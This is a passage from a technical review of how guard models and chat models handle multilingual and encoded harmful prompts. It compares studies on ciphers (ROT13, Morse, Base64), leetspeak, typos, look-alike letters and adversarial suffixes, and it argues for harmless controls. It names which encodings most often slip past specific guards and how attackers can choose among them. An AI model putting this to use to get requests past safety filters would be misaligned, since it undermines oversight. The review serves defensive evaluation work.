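Abdullahi and colleagues report that PolyGuard and Nemotron v3 missed the most violations in English, and suggest that multilingual training may have weakened their performance in English. But Nemotron v3's F1 was almost 20 points lower in the African languages, even though it missed fewer violations there than in English. Unless the proportion of violations changed a great deal, its precision must have dropped because it raised more false alarms. A guard that tends to flag text it processes poorly would produce the same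 pattern.

General-purpose models did at least as well as the specialised guards. All seven scored between 94 and 99 in English, which suggests that the violations were easy to spot for a model given the rules. When both texts were in an African language, the best score was 80.6, from the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek 3.1. In that setting, a selection of models had average error rates of 24% in Swahili and 44% in Nyanja, although the Nyanja figure is based on only 39 items.

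### Categories taken from regional law

*ML-BENCH&GUARD* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) takes its categories of harm from 17 laws, drafts and official guidelines on AI. GPT-5 went through each document article by article and extracted the prohibitions in the original language. Language models then wrote queries that break each rule, along with harmless versions that keep most of the wording but reverse the intent. They also wrote a harder version of each query that resembles a routine professional request. The resulting benchmark, ML-Bench, has 56,000 items in 14 languages, 22,000 of them for testing. The items were not translated, but they were written by models rather than local people.

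Five language models were given the relevant rule and labelled each item, and the team kept only items on which at least four agreed. In the first version of the paper, people agreed with these labels 94.3% of the time on a sample of 50 items per language. A later version, which renames the benchmark BabelSafe, reports a new check with an average agreement of 81.6%, and only 72.6% for chatbot responses. Those responses are deliberately borderline, so people would probably also disagree with the labels on some of the items that guards get wrong.

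The benchmark is less local than its 14 languages suggest. Dutch, German, Italian and Spanish all rely on the EU AI Act alone. The earlier version also used only the Act for Hindi, as a stand-in, but the later version dropped the language. Many of the rules also concern companies that build or deploy AI. They forbid things like hiding a required label on AI-generated content or running a system without human oversight, which rarely involve slurs or euphemisms.

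The table shows each guard's F1 on the simple queries. For the disguised queries, it shows how often each guard flagged harmful items and how often it flagged harmless ones. The harm gap is the difference between those two rates.

| Guard | F1, simple | F1, disguised | Harmful flagged, disguised | Harmless flagged, disguised | Harm gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 48 | 47 | 47% | 45% | 2 |
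| Llama Guard 3 8B | 49 | 6 | 3% | 1% | 2 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 61 | 8 | 4% | 0% | 4 |
| Nemotron v3 | 62 | 23 | 13% | 0% | 13 |
| PolyGuard-Qwen | 72 | 34 | 21% | 2% | 19 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 85 | 84 | 72% | 0% | 72 |
| ML-Guard 7B | 97 | 90 | 97% | 19% | 78 |

The 1-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3 flags harmful and harmless queries at almost the same rate, so its verdicts hardly distinguish between them. It still gets a higher F1 score than PolyGuard-Qwen on disguised queries.

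Only the two guards at the bottom of the table received the rule along with each query, and Zhao and colleagues trained ML-Guard, their own guard, partly on items made from the same rules and templates. In the later version, they withheld a tenth of the rules during the first stage of training and tested the guard on those. Its F1 was 83 on simple queries and 82 on disguised ones when it received the unfamiliar rule, and 72 and 69 when it did not. Much of its ability therefore carries over to new rules, but the scores in the table overstate how well it would do on them.

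The guards with fixed categories did far better on other multilingual tests. On RTP-LX, Zhao and colleagues measured an F1 of 96 for PolyGuard-Qwen and 97 for Nemotron v3. Both can evidently read many languages, yet they missed about four fifths or more of the disguised harmful queries in ML-Bench. A high score on one list of harms did not predict the score on another, even when the text was not ciphered or encoded.

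Zhao and colleagues also optimised text to get past a small PolyGuard model and added it to the disguised harmful queries. PolyGuard-Qwen's catch rate fell from 21% to 7%, and the catch rate of gpt-oss-safeguard, a guard from another developer, fell from 72% to 44%. The attack did not work on Nemotron v3, which caught 18% of the queries with the added text and 13% without it.

### The language of the policy

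A guard that reads a policy must process both the policy and the text it judges, and either may be in a language it handles poorly. *Evaluating Multilingual, Context-Aware Guardrails*, a Mozilla.ai study that combines work by Roya Pakzad and Daniel Nissani, varied the language of both. It used 30 questions that asylum seekers or asylum officers might ask, each written in English and Farsi. Three generators produced 60 replies each, and three guards judged every reply against English and Farsi versions of the same policy.

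Under the policy, answers should be practical, accurate and respectful as well as safe. General lists of harm miss some of the dangers in this setting. For example, seemingly harmless advice to contact one's own embassy could expose a political asylum seeker to arrest or persecution.

Changing only the language of the policy often changed the verdict. Glider, a guard that scores replies on a five-point scale, changed its score by two points or more on 36% to 53% of the replies, depending on which model wrote them. A yes-or-no guard based on GPT-5-nano reversed its verdict on 10% to 21%. It rejected 11 of Mistral Small's 30 English replies under the English policy but only three under the Farsi one. The third guard, FlowJudge, changed its score by two points or more on at most 3.3% of the replies, but it gave nearly everything a high score, so its stability is weak evidence of how well it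 understood the policy.

Random variation may explain some of these changes. Glider and FlowJudge judged each reply only once under each policy. The GPT-5-nano figures are averages of three runs, but the study doesn't report how often that guard changed its verdict when the policy stayed the same.

The effect of the reply's language is harder to measure, because the generators wrote different answers in Farsi and English. A Farsi-speaking researcher therefore scored the replies as well. Her average score was lower for the Farsi replies from all three generators. FlowJudge, using the English policy, rated the Farsi replies higher for two of them. For Mistral Small, the researcher's average was 3.55 in Farsi and 4.10 in English, while FlowJudge's was 4.65 and 4.20. FlowJudge was most lenient where the answers were worse. Only one person scored the replies, and to only 30 questions, so the comparison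 shows that such errors occur but not how common they are.

UbuntuGuard is a larger test of policy language, since its two African-language settings differ only in the language of the policy. Switching the policy from English to an African language lowered F1 by almost 30 points for the larger gpt-oss-safeguard and about seven for the smaller one, but raised it by almost eight for DynaGuard. An English policy is therefore not always better, and an operator would have to test both. Qwen3Guard's score also rose by more than 11 points, although it has fixed categories, which suggests that the policy text was part of its input and affected its verdicts.

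### Comparing scores between languages

When each language has its own test items, a difference in score may come from the items instead of the language. Mustafa and Wu describe a hate speech competition in Assamese, Bengali, Bodo and English where the best system had a higher F1 in Bodo (0.85) than in English (0.81), although Bodo had the fewest resources of the four. The organisers attribute this partly to better data. Annotators agreed more often on the Bodo items (0.63) than on the English ones (0.37), and the Bodo items were easier on average.

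ML-Bench has the same problem, since it has 157 rules for Chinese and only 10 for Turkish. Equal scores in the two languages would not show that a guard handles them equally well. UbuntuGuard avoids part of the problem because every African-language item has an English original. But its English score covers 2,449 items, including originals whose translations the filter removed, so the drop from English may reflect the different set of items as well as the language. The Ewe items come from Ghana and the Swahili items from Kenya, so those two sets also differ in subject matter.

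Locally written sets are better for comparing several guards in one language, because every guard is tested on the same items. A parallel set such as PolyGuardPrompts is better for comparing one guard across languages, despite its translation errors and missing harms. Human revision can reduce the translation errors. LinguaSafe, another multilingual set, combined machine translation with rewriting by a language model and then by people, which cut the error rate from 71% to 12% in Bengali and from 36% to 3% in Malay. However, its material still began in English, and its harm categories come from Western lists.

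A test could combine the two designs by translating locally written items into English. If a guard missed a harmful item in both versions, it probably did not recognise the harm, whereas a miss only in the original would suggest that the language was the problem. Such pairs are much easier to make with ciphers and other reversible encodings, because decoding recovers the exact original and its label still applies.

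## Guard accuracy on plain and encoded versions of the same prompts

To find out how much an encoding weakens a guard, researchers run the guard on a set of harmful prompts in plain text, encode every prompt with the same rule, and run it again. Statisticians call this a paired design. The topics, wording and labels stay the same, so the encoding accounts for the change in the miss rate:

loss = miss rate on encoded prompts − miss rate on plain prompts

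If a guard misses 1 of 100 plain prompts and 74 of the same prompts when they are encoded, its accuracy drops by 73 percentage points. At least 73 prompts that it caught in plain text now get through. The drop is a net figure because encoding can also make a guard flag a prompt that it missed before. A guard that misses 28% of the plain prompts can drop by at most 72 points, so it may seem less affected than a better guard even when both miss every encoded prompt. The drop is therefore hard to interpret without the plain miss rate.

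The comparison is fair only if the encoding is the only change. *Quad-State Safety Evaluation of Open-Weight Large Language Models on Non-Canonical Inputs* (2026), which tests generators rather than guards, uses a program to turn each of 300 plain prompts into six variants by fixed rules. But the Base64 variant also adds emoji and an instruction to decode the text and follow it. A guard might react to that instruction regardless of what the encoded text contains. To isolate the effect of the encoding, a tester would have to put the same additions around the plain prompt.

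### Fifteen models and 100 harmful prompts

Bassani and Sanchez, of the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, applied the paired design to 13 guard models and to two set-ups of Mistral 7B, a general-purpose model that they prompted to act as a guard. They took the 100 harmful prompts in SimpleSafetyTests and tested 15 ways of rewriting them. They also tested some attack templates, which add new text to a prompt.

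Five of these were kinds of typo. Software picked out the keywords in each prompt and made one random typo in each keyword, taking any wrong letters from neighbouring keys. Six more disguised the keywords, for example by removing the vowels, putting spaces between the letters, swapping syllables or using leetspeak. Three were ciphers in the study's broad sense (ROT13, Morse code and Unicode numbers) and changed the whole prompt. For the last, Bassani and Sanchez rewrote every prompt by hand in veiled language, using euphemisms and hints, because automatic methods often changed the meaning.

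The table shows the percentage of harmful prompts that some of the guards missed. The averages cover all 15 models.

| Guard | Plain | Leetspeak | No vowels | Veiled | ROT13 | Morse | Unicode numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 1 | 10 | 22 | 32 | 74 | 100 | 71 |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 3 | 7 | 24 | 34 | 86 | 30 | 0 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 8 | 40 | 48 | 50 | 96 | 100 | 100 |
| Aegis-Guard Defensive | 0 | 2 | 17 | 21 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
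| Granite Guardian 3.1 8B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 21 | 100 | 0 |
| MD-Judge | 3 | 23 | 50 | 39 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 28 | 41 | 55 | 49 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Average of 15 models | 7 | 13 | 28 | 30 | 75 | 82 | 52 |

The results for Llama Guard 3 8B matter most because it accounted for 56% of guard model downloads from Hugging Face in February 2025. It catches nearly every plain prompt but misses every prompt in Morse code and about three quarters of those in ROT13. Such failures can't be predicted from accuracy on plain prompts. For example, MD-Judge and Llama Guard 3 1B both miss 3% of plain prompts, but one misses every prompt in Unicode numbers and the other misses none.

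Only three of the 15 models caught more than one of the 100 prompts in Morse code. Those three also flagged at least 94% of harmless text in Morse, so their results on the harmful prompts are misleading.

The ciphers lower guard accuracy far more than the keyword disguises do, but this may be partly because they change more of the text. Leetspeak altered only the keywords, while ROT13 altered every letter. A guard that misses 10% of prompts with leetspeak keywords might miss many more if the whole prompt were in leetspeak.

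Unlike the other versions, veiled language uses plain English with no encoding, yet Llama Guard 3 8B still misses 32% of the prompts. The harmful label is more debatable here than for a cipher, because a hint can be less clearly harmful than the request it replaces. Even so, the result suggests that a guard can process the words correctly and still misclassify the prompt.

### The best mutation for each prompt

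For each group of rewritings, Bassani and Sanchez also report a row called "Best", from the attacker's point of view. A prompt counts as missed in this row if at least one rewriting in the group gets it past the guard. With five kinds of typo, Llama Guard 3 8B misses between 6% and 13% of prompts for any single kind, but 20% when the attacker can choose the most effective typo for each prompt. With six keyword disguises, the single rates run from 2% to 22% and the best-of-six rate is 32%. (The text of the paper has 30%, but the results table has 32%.)

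The combined rate in this row must lie between the highest single rate and the sum of the single rates. If the typos had fooled the guard independently, the five rates would have combined to about 39%. The actual figure is about half that, so different typos must tend to get the same prompts through. Some prompts are presumably already so close to the guard's threshold that any disturbance gets them past it.

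For ciphers, the best-of-three rate is 100% for 12 of the 15 models. The exceptions are Granite Guardian 3 2B at 43%, Aegis-Guard Defensive at 50% and Llama Guard 3 1B at 89%. An attacker would have to know which cipher works or be able to try several, but trying three takes little effort.

Adding another rewriting to a group can only raise its best-of rate or leave it unchanged. The best-of rates for the six disguises and the three ciphers are therefore not directly comparable, and neither is an upper limit on what an attacker could achieve. A fourth cipher might have removed the three exceptions.

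### What the 100 prompts can support

A set of 100 prompts can show a large drop in a guard's accuracy, but it is too small to reliably show small differences between guards. If a guard misses 74 of 100 prompts, its miss rate on similar prompts could plausibly be from about 65% to 82%, so a difference of two or three points between guards may be chance. If a guard misses all 100, its miss rate on similar prompts is very likely above 96%.

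The prompts are also unusually blatant. Bassani and Sanchez say their results can reveal a guard's weaknesses but cannot show that it is robust, because a guard that passes may still fail on subtler requests. They tested only in English and mostly on models of up to about 10 billion parameters, and they did not test closed or commercial systems such as OpenAI's moderation filter.

The study used these three ciphers because most language models had probably seen them in training. ROT13 is a very common cipher, and only one of the 25 Caesar shifts. A guard's base model has probably had less practice with rarer ciphers or unusual shifts, so the guard may well do worse on those than on the three tested. This is a guess, because the study did not include such encodings.

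### Unread text and wrong verdicts

*Unread or Unenforced* (2026) points out that a miss rate counts both text the guard couldn't read and text it read but misjudged, and that these failures need different fixes. More safety training could correct the misjudgments, but it may do little for a guard that cannot read the text.

The same paper tries to separate them with a probe, a small classifier trained on the guard's internal activations instead of on the text. The probe was trained to recognise harmful content in plain prompts, then run unchanged on the activations from encoded prompts. If the probe detects harm in a prompt that the guard labels "harmless", the guard seems to have represented the harmful content without using it in its verdict.

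Such a result is easy to get by mistake, because a probe may respond to a surface feature that is more common in the harmful prompts, such as length, even if the guard has decoded nothing. The researchers therefore also looked at encodings that the guard's base model could never decode, since a probe that reacts to those cannot be detecting decoded meaning. This control ruled out several cases, including the largest, in which the guard had seemed to decode the content but not act on it.

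A simpler test is to decode the prompt before passing it to the guard. If the guard then catches the prompt, it missed the encoded version mainly because it couldn't decode the text.

### Decoding first

*DecipherGuard* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) tested Llama Guard 3 8B on 1,879 harmful prompts from four datasets, in plain text and under each of ten attacks. The guard blocked 81.6% of the plain prompts and, on average, 57.5% of the attacks. The plain-text figure is much lower than the 99% Bassani and Sanchez found for the same guard on SimpleSafetyTests, which supports their warning that this test set is easy.

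Three of the ten attacks encode or translate the prompt, and the guard did worst on those. The last column shows results for DecipherGuard, which decodes the prompt before passing it to a fine-tuned Llama Guard.

| Form of the prompt | Blocked by Llama Guard 3 8B | Blocked by DecipherGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Base64 | 2.6% | 98.7% |
| Caesar cipher | 4.8% | 84.9% |
| Zulu translation | 32.7% | 76.3% |

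Llama Guard blocked 4.8% of the Caesar prompts here, but it caught 26% of the ROT13 prompts in the Joint Research Centre study. The two studies used different prompts, and the shifts and surrounding instructions may also have differed. A single "Caesar cipher" figure is therefore not a good measure of how well a guard handles that cipher family.

DecipherGuard first tries to decode the prompt as Base64. If that fails, it identifies the language, and if the language is Zulu, it sends the text to Google Translate. Otherwise it tries the Caesar shifts one by one until the language detector recognises English. Decoding adds about 38 milliseconds to the 333 the guard takes, almost entirely because of the Caesar shifts.

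The gains in the table come from two changes at once, because Yang and colleagues also fine-tuned the guard on 940 of the attack prompts. They do report the effect of decoding alone, but only as an average over all ten attacks. It raised the blocking rate from 57.7% to 76.2%. (The starting point differs slightly from the earlier 57.5% because they measured it on part of the data.)

If decoding left the other seven attacks unchanged, the whole 18.6-point gain in the average came from the three attacks it was designed for. Those three made up three tenths of the prompts, so their average blocking rate would have risen by about 62 points, from 13% to about 75%, close to the 82% for plain text. Most of Llama Guard's loss on these prompts evidently came from failing to read the encoded text, because it caught the majority of them once it received them in English.

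The fine-tuning results are harder to interpret. Without any decoding, the fine-tuned guard blocked 92.3% of the attacks, and decoding raised this only to 94.1%. The fine-tuning examples were all attack prompts labeled "unsafe", so the guard may have learned to flag anything that looks like an attack. The 2,000 harmless prompts in the test were all in plain text, so flagging every piece of Base64 would not have raised the guard's false alarm rate.

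*Reflex-Guard* (2026) reports a similar result for a much smaller guard, which classifies prompts from numerical summaries of their meaning. The guard caught 7 of 100 harmful Base64 prompts without preprocessing, and all 100 after the system cleaned up and decoded the text. Its average score rose from 0.09 to 0.63, with scores above 0.25 counted as harmful.

A decoder of this kind handles only the encodings its designers built in. DecipherGuard's decoder tries every Caesar shift but has no step for Morse code or Unicode numbers. Prompts in those encodings would reach the guard still encoded, and Llama Guard 3 8B missed most or all such prompts in the Joint Research Centre study.

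A guard trained on one cipher can still miss harmful requests written in a slightly different version of it. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) describes a guard trained partly on disguised text, including a cipher that imitates typing in the wrong keyboard layout. The test used a version of the cipher that treated six Cyrillic letters differently, and the guard missed 67.5% of the harmful requests written in it. The miss rate fell to 12.5% after the developers made the two versions match and rebalanced the disguised examples in the training data. The rebalancing may be responsible for part of the improvement, so the figures don't isolate the effect of the six letters.

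### Encoded prompts in TRACE

The guards in the Joint Research Centre study date from 2025 or earlier. In *TRACE*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested 18 guards, including newer ones, on prompts in English and Chinese. They took harmful prompts from S-Eval, an earlier benchmark, and harmless ones from WildChat, a collection of real conversations. Four small reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, then responded to the prompts. Two were ordinary models, and the other two were versions edited to suppress refusals.

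The benchmark has 5,000 items, each with a prompt, a reasoning trace and a final response. Three larger language models labelled each part as safe or unsafe, and the benchmark uses the majority label. Human annotators relabelled 1,000 random items, and their chance-corrected agreement with the majority labels was 0.84.

One of the ten attack types in TRACE encodes the prompt with methods such as Caesar ciphers and Base64 and tells the generator to decode it and answer. The table gives F1 for all prompts and for the parts of these encoded items.

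| Guard | All prompts | Encoded prompts | Reasoning after encoded prompts | Responses to encoded prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PolyGuard 8B | 91.2 | 4.6 | 15.3 | 29.9 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 88.4 | 43.5 | 3.7 | 5.7 |
| YuFeng-XGuard 8B | 88.3 | 48.4 | 38.9 | 35.2 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 87.0 | 15.2 | 3.7 | 8.1 |
| WildGuard | 86.4 | 0.0 | 22.7 | 2.9 |
| Nemotron v3 | 86.0 | 28.6 | 5.6 | 8.3 |
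| Llama Guard 3 8B | 73.1 | 55.0 | 1.9 | 2.9 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 60.5 | 47.3 | 55.5 | 40.1 |

PolyGuard has the highest score of all 18 guards on the full set of prompts and one of the lowest on the encoded ones. But the encoded prompts are different requests from the rest, so this is not a paired comparison. The share of harmful items also differs, which affects F1.

Wu and colleagues do not give the size of the encoded subset, but it is possible to work it out from the scores. The two ShieldGemma models, one with 2 billion parameters and one with 9 billion, have identical F1 scores on every part of it. That is what would happen if both flagged everything. A guard that flags everything has a recall of 1, and its precision is simply the share of harmful items, p. So:

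F1 = 2p / (1 + p), and therefore p = F1 / (2 − F1)

If ShieldGemma flags every encoded prompt as unsafe, its F1 of 47.32% implies that 31% of those prompts are labelled unsafe. The smallest subset that fits all nine of its scores (for prompts, reasoning and responses, in English, Chinese and both together) has 271 items, 241 of them in English. Across the 271 items, 84 prompts, 104 reasoning traces and 68 responses are labelled unsafe.

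If every item had been harmful, F1 would have depended only on recall, R:

F1 = 2R / (1 + R), and therefore R = F1 / (2 − F1)

The formula converts PolyGuard's score of 4.6% to a recall of about 2.4%. Using the real class balance gives almost the same answer, since the score is consistent with catching 2 of the 84 harmful prompts and raising one false alarm. The formula is badly wrong for ShieldGemma, converting its 47.3% to a recall of 31% although the guard apparently flagged every harmful prompt.

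The class balance explains little of PolyGuard's drop in F1. On the full set, it missed 9.6% of harmful prompts and flagged 9.1% of harmless ones. At those error rates, its F1 on a set with 31% harmful prompts would still be about 86.

A guard that flags everything would score 47.3 on the encoded prompts, which is a better baseline for judging these results. Only four of the 18 guards score higher, and the best, Llama Guard 3 8B, beats the baseline by less than eight points. Three guards score zero, including Octopus, even though it had been fine-tuned on S-Eval data, the same source as the prompts.

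### Doubts about the labels

The three labelling models called 187 of the 271 encoded prompts safe, even though all 271 started out as harmful requests. One possible reason is that some of the prompts may not decode to the original request, or to anything at all. In *S-Eval*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a language model to write all the attack prompts, including the encoded ones, instead of using a fixed program to encode them. A language model can make mistakes in a cipher, although another model looked for meaningless results.

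The labelling models may also have failed to decode some correctly encoded prompts. If such a prompt was harmful, a guard that recognised the harm would be marked as raising a false alarm. The label counts give some support for this. Harmful prompts are more common than harmful reasoning traces across the whole benchmark (57% against 46%), but the encoded items include 104 harmful traces and only 84 harmful prompts. At least 20 encoded prompts labelled safe were therefore followed by reasoning labelled unsafe. A generator may sometimes have produced harmful text in reply to a harmless or garbled prompt, but it may also have decoded a harmful request that the labelling models missed.

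The human check doesn't help much with this question. If encoded items make up about 5% of the benchmark, a random sample of 1,000 would contain only about 54 of them, and strong agreement on the rest could hide many errors among the encoded items.

Most guards would probably still score low with better labels. PolyGuard, for example, seems to have flagged only 3 of 271 prompts, which means it missed nearly all the harmful ones, however many there were. The labels matter more for guards that flagged a moderate number of prompts, because some of the flags counted as false alarms may have been correct.

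### Reasoning and responses after an encoded prompt

In TRACE, most guards handle encoded prompts no better when they check what the generator writes, even though the generator has already done the decoding. Qwen3Guard 8B has an F1 of 83.6 on all final responses but 5.7 on responses to encoded prompts. Its F1 on reasoning traces falls from 75.7 to 3.7. On encoded prompts, no guard beats the F1 of 55.5 from flagging every trace, and only two beat the 40.1 from flagging every response, by about two points at most.

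Most of the output was probably in ordinary English or Chinese, so this result does not mean that the guards failed to read encoded output. Wu and colleagues never describe the reasoning or responses as encoded, and the attack has the generator decode the request and answer it rather than answer in cipher.

However, each guard received the encoded prompt together with the reasoning or the response. The prompt, which the guard could not read, may have changed its verdict on the text it could read. The output may also have been unusual in other ways, for example because a small generator had decoded only half of the request. Running the guards on the same responses without the prompts would show how much of the loss comes from the encoded text.

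## Harmless encoded text as a control

A test of encoded text needs a harmless control, because a guard that flags everything it cannot read scores perfectly on encoded harmful prompts. The tester encodes harmless text the same way and counts how often the guard flags it. A guard that reads the encoding will allow most of the harmless items, while one that reacts to the format will flag them too.

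The harm gap combines this false alarm rate with the miss rate:

harm gap = share of harmful items flagged − share of harmless items flagged = 1 − miss rate − false alarm rate

A perfect guard has a gap of 1. A guard that flags everything, nothing, or items at random has a gap of 0. A negative gap means the guard flags harmless items more often than harmful ones. The gap depends on the threshold but, unlike F1, not on the proportion of harmful items in the test.

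Few researchers run this control. Zhang and colleagues read 11 papers on attacks that encode or otherwise transform prompts, and two benchmarks of needless refusals. Only one of the 13, by Handa and colleagues, enciphered a set of harmless prompts and reported how often they were wrongly treated as unsafe. The highest rate it reported was 40%.

### One hundred harmless prompts in cipher

As a control in their test of 15 models, Bassani and Sanchez altered 100 harmless prompts with the same typos, keyword disguises and ciphers they used on the harmful ones. They left out only the veiled language.

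Granite Guardian 3 2B, one of IBM's guard models, caught all 100 harmful prompts in Morse code but also flagged all 100 harmless ones, so its harm gap is 1 − 0.00 − 1.00 = 0. In ROT13, it missed 43% of the harmful prompts and flagged 29% of the harmless ones, for a harm gap of 1 − 0.43 − 0.29 = 0.28.

No model had a gap above 0.28 on any cipher. Of the 45 results (15 models on three ciphers), 29 are exactly zero and six are negative. On plain text, the same models have gaps between 0.72 and 0.99. The table shows seven of the models.

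| Guard | False alarms, ROT13 | False alarms, Morse | False alarms, Unicode numbers | Gap, plain | Gap, ROT13 | Gap, Morse | Gap, Unicode numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3 2B | 29% | 100% | 100% | 0.96 | 0.28 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 8B | 74% | 0% | 100% | 0.98 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 0% | 94% | 100% | 0.96 | 0.14 | −0.24 | 0.00 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 3% | 0% | 48% | 0.99 | 0.23 | 0.00 | −0.19 |
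| Aegis-Guard Defensive | 32% | 100% | 100% | 0.99 | 0.18 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| MD-Judge | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.97 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.72 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

In a test with only harmful prompts, Aegis-Guard Defensive scores perfectly on Morse code and MD-Judge looks useless. Adding harmless prompts as a control shows that neither model distinguishes harmful Morse from harmless Morse. They differ only in the label they give to text they can't decode, and a model's label can change with the encoding. Granite Guardian 3.1 8B, for example, flags everything in Unicode numbers and nothing in Morse.

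Bassani and Sanchez's conclusion that guards do not understand ciphered requests fits the results for Morse and Unicode numbers, but it is less clearly right for ROT13. Llama Guard 3 8B flagged 26 harmful prompts in ROT13 and only three harmless ones, a difference that is very unlikely to be due to chance. The model may recognise a few words in ROT13, which is the most common Caesar shift.

A gap of this size can also come from surface differences between the prompts, such as length. In JailbreakBench, a widely used set of 100 harmful prompts and 100 harmless ones on the same topics, the harmful prompts average 86 characters and the harmless ones 74. Most encodings preserve that difference. *Unread or Unenforced* calculated the harm gap that a rule based only on length could reach on these prompts if it flagged as many of them as the real guards did, and got between 0.21 and 0.34, depending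 on the guard and the encoding. Bassani and Sanchez do not report whether their harmless prompts match the harmful ones in length or topic, so even the 0.28 is weak evidence that a guard decoded anything. Some such surface difference presumably explains the −0.24 for Llama Guard 3 1B in Morse, since harmlessness itself should not make a guard flag a request more often.

### Leetspeak and ordinary typos

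The control also changes how guards compare on milder disguises. Granite Guardian 3.1 8B missed none of the harmful prompts whose keywords were in leetspeak, while Llama Guard 3 8B missed 10%. But Granite Guardian also flagged 92% of the harmless prompts in leetspeak, compared with 21% for Llama Guard. Their harm gaps are 0.08 and 0.69 respectively, so Llama Guard is much better at distinguishing harmful leetspeak prompts from harmless ones.

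Granite Guardian 3.1 8B does not flag every unusual spelling. When spaces separated the letters of each keyword, it missed one harmful prompt and raised no false alarms. Bassani and Sanchez suspect that the Granite models learned to treat particular disguises as a sign of harm. Similarly, *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026) found that inserting a single token common in attack data raised refusals of harmless requests by 40–50%, both in models trained to resist attacks and in separate prompt guards. Comparable tokens not typical of attacks did not have this effect.

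Typos are far more common than Morse code in harmless requests. With one typo in each keyword, Granite Guardian 3 2B flagged 40% to 62% of the harmless prompts, depending on the kind of typo. The other three Granite models flagged 7% to 27%, and no other model flagged more than 3%. The Granite models also missed almost none of the misspelled harmful prompts, so a test using only harmful prompts would rank them as the most robust guards in the study.

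### Two guards on matched prompts

JailbreakBench is a better control because each harmless prompt shares a topic with a harmful one. *Unread or Unenforced* ran Llama Guard 3 8B and WildGuard on all 200 prompts, in plain text and in 19 encodings. A sentence naming the encoding came before each encoded prompt.

Neither guard flagged more than 2% of the harmful prompts in any of the 12 ciphers and byte encodings, so the harm gap there cannot exceed 0.02. Both guards still partly worked when Cyrillic look-alikes replaced Latin letters or invisible zero-width characters separated the letters.

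| Guard and form | Harmful flagged | Harmless flagged | Harm gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B, plain | 98% | 23% | 0.75 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B, look-alikes | 92% | 39% | 0.53 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B, zero-width | 83% | 29% | 0.54 |
| WildGuard, plain | 99% | 45% | 0.54 |
| WildGuard, look-alikes | 75% | 23% | 0.52 |
| WildGuard, zero-width | 71% | 23% | 0.48 |

With look-alikes, WildGuard's catch rate on harmful prompts fell by 24 points, but its false alarms fell by almost as much, so its harm gap barely changed. Llama Guard's catch rate fell by only six points, partly because it flagged more prompts overall, and its harm gap shrank by 0.22. Testing only harmful prompts would therefore make WildGuard look far more affected than Llama Guard. An operator who cares most about missed harmful prompts may still prefer Llama Guard on this text because it catches more of them.

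Llama Guard 3 8B's results for character codes vary between studies, as they do for Caesar ciphers. It flagged 29% of the harmful prompts written in Unicode numbers in the Joint Research Centre study, but none of those written in decimal character codes here, although the two encodings work on the same principle. The studies differ in their prompts and in the added sentence.

Results on harmful requests alone are even more misleading in *HiveTraceGuard-Pro*, which tested 15 guards on Russian text. It disguised both harmful and harmless requests with mild methods such as changed capitalisation and the wrong keyboard layout. Llama Guard 4 12B missed 38% of the plain harmful requests and only 16% of the disguised ones, but its false alarm rate also rose from 7% to 24%. Its harm gap therefore rose only from 0.55 to 0.60, a much smaller improvement than the harmful requests alone would suggest.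 The comparison is not strictly paired, because the plain set includes requests that have no disguised version. Qwen3Guard 8B did best on the disguised requests, with a gap of 0.80, so guards can keep most of their ability when the disguise is this mild.

### When chat models refuse both

The most thorough use of this control measures refusals by chat models instead of labels from guards, but the calculation is the same. In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, Zhang and colleagues tested four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on the harmful and harmless prompts from JailbreakBench. Each model received both sets in three forms: plain, encoded with Cyrillic look-alikes inside an attack template, and unencoded inside the same template. Each of the six conditions had 100 prompts. The template describes the request as encoded and names the encoding. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini classified each reply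 as a refusal or not.

| Model | Encoded harmful refused | Encoded harmless refused | Gap, plain | Gap, template only | Gap, encoded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99% | 99% | 0.82 | 0.16 | 0.00 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 91% | 30% | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 93% | 48% | 0.79 | 0.52 | 0.45 |
| Mistral 7B | 91% | 63% | 0.37 | 0.48 | 0.28 |

Refusals of encoded harmful prompts differ by only 0.08 across the four models. Llama 3.1 8B looks slightly safer than Qwen2.5 7B, yet it refuses every kind of encoded request at the same rate, while Qwen still answers most of the harmless ones. Mistral 7B refused just 38% of the harmful prompts in plain text and 91% when they were encoded. A harmful-only test would present that as an improvement in safety, although the model's harm gap fell from 0.37 to 0.28. (That fall is small enough to be chance.)

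The template-only condition separates the effect of the announcement from the effect of the changed letters. For Llama 3.1 8B, the announcement caused most of the loss. The model refused 10% of the plain harmless prompts and 83% of the same prompts when they were put in the template with their letters unchanged. The template had little effect on Qwen2.5 7B, whose loss came entirely from the encoding. The template figures come from a separate run, in which the other gaps differed from those in the table by up to 0.06.

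*Unread or Unenforced* ran the same kind of check on Llama Guard 3 8B and WildGuard. The added sentence had little effect on either guard, so the results for chat models don't carry over directly.

### The readability check and a second encoding

A harm gap of zero is hard to interpret if the model can't read the encoding, so Zhang and colleagues asked each model to write out the decoded prompts. The models recovered between 88% and 98% of the harmful prompts in look-alikes. They read the harmless prompts about as well, except for Tülu 3, which recovered 88% of the harmful prompts but only 78% of the harmless ones. Llama 3.1 8B could read nearly all the requests and still refused harmful and harmless ones equally often.

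Models sometimes reply to an encoded prompt by repeating it. The judge was instructed to count these echoes as refusals, which introduced an error into the scoring. Zhang and colleagues therefore also recalculated each harm gap without the echoes and rejected the result if the gap changed by more than its margin of error. Of seven encodings, only two passed both checks on more than one model.

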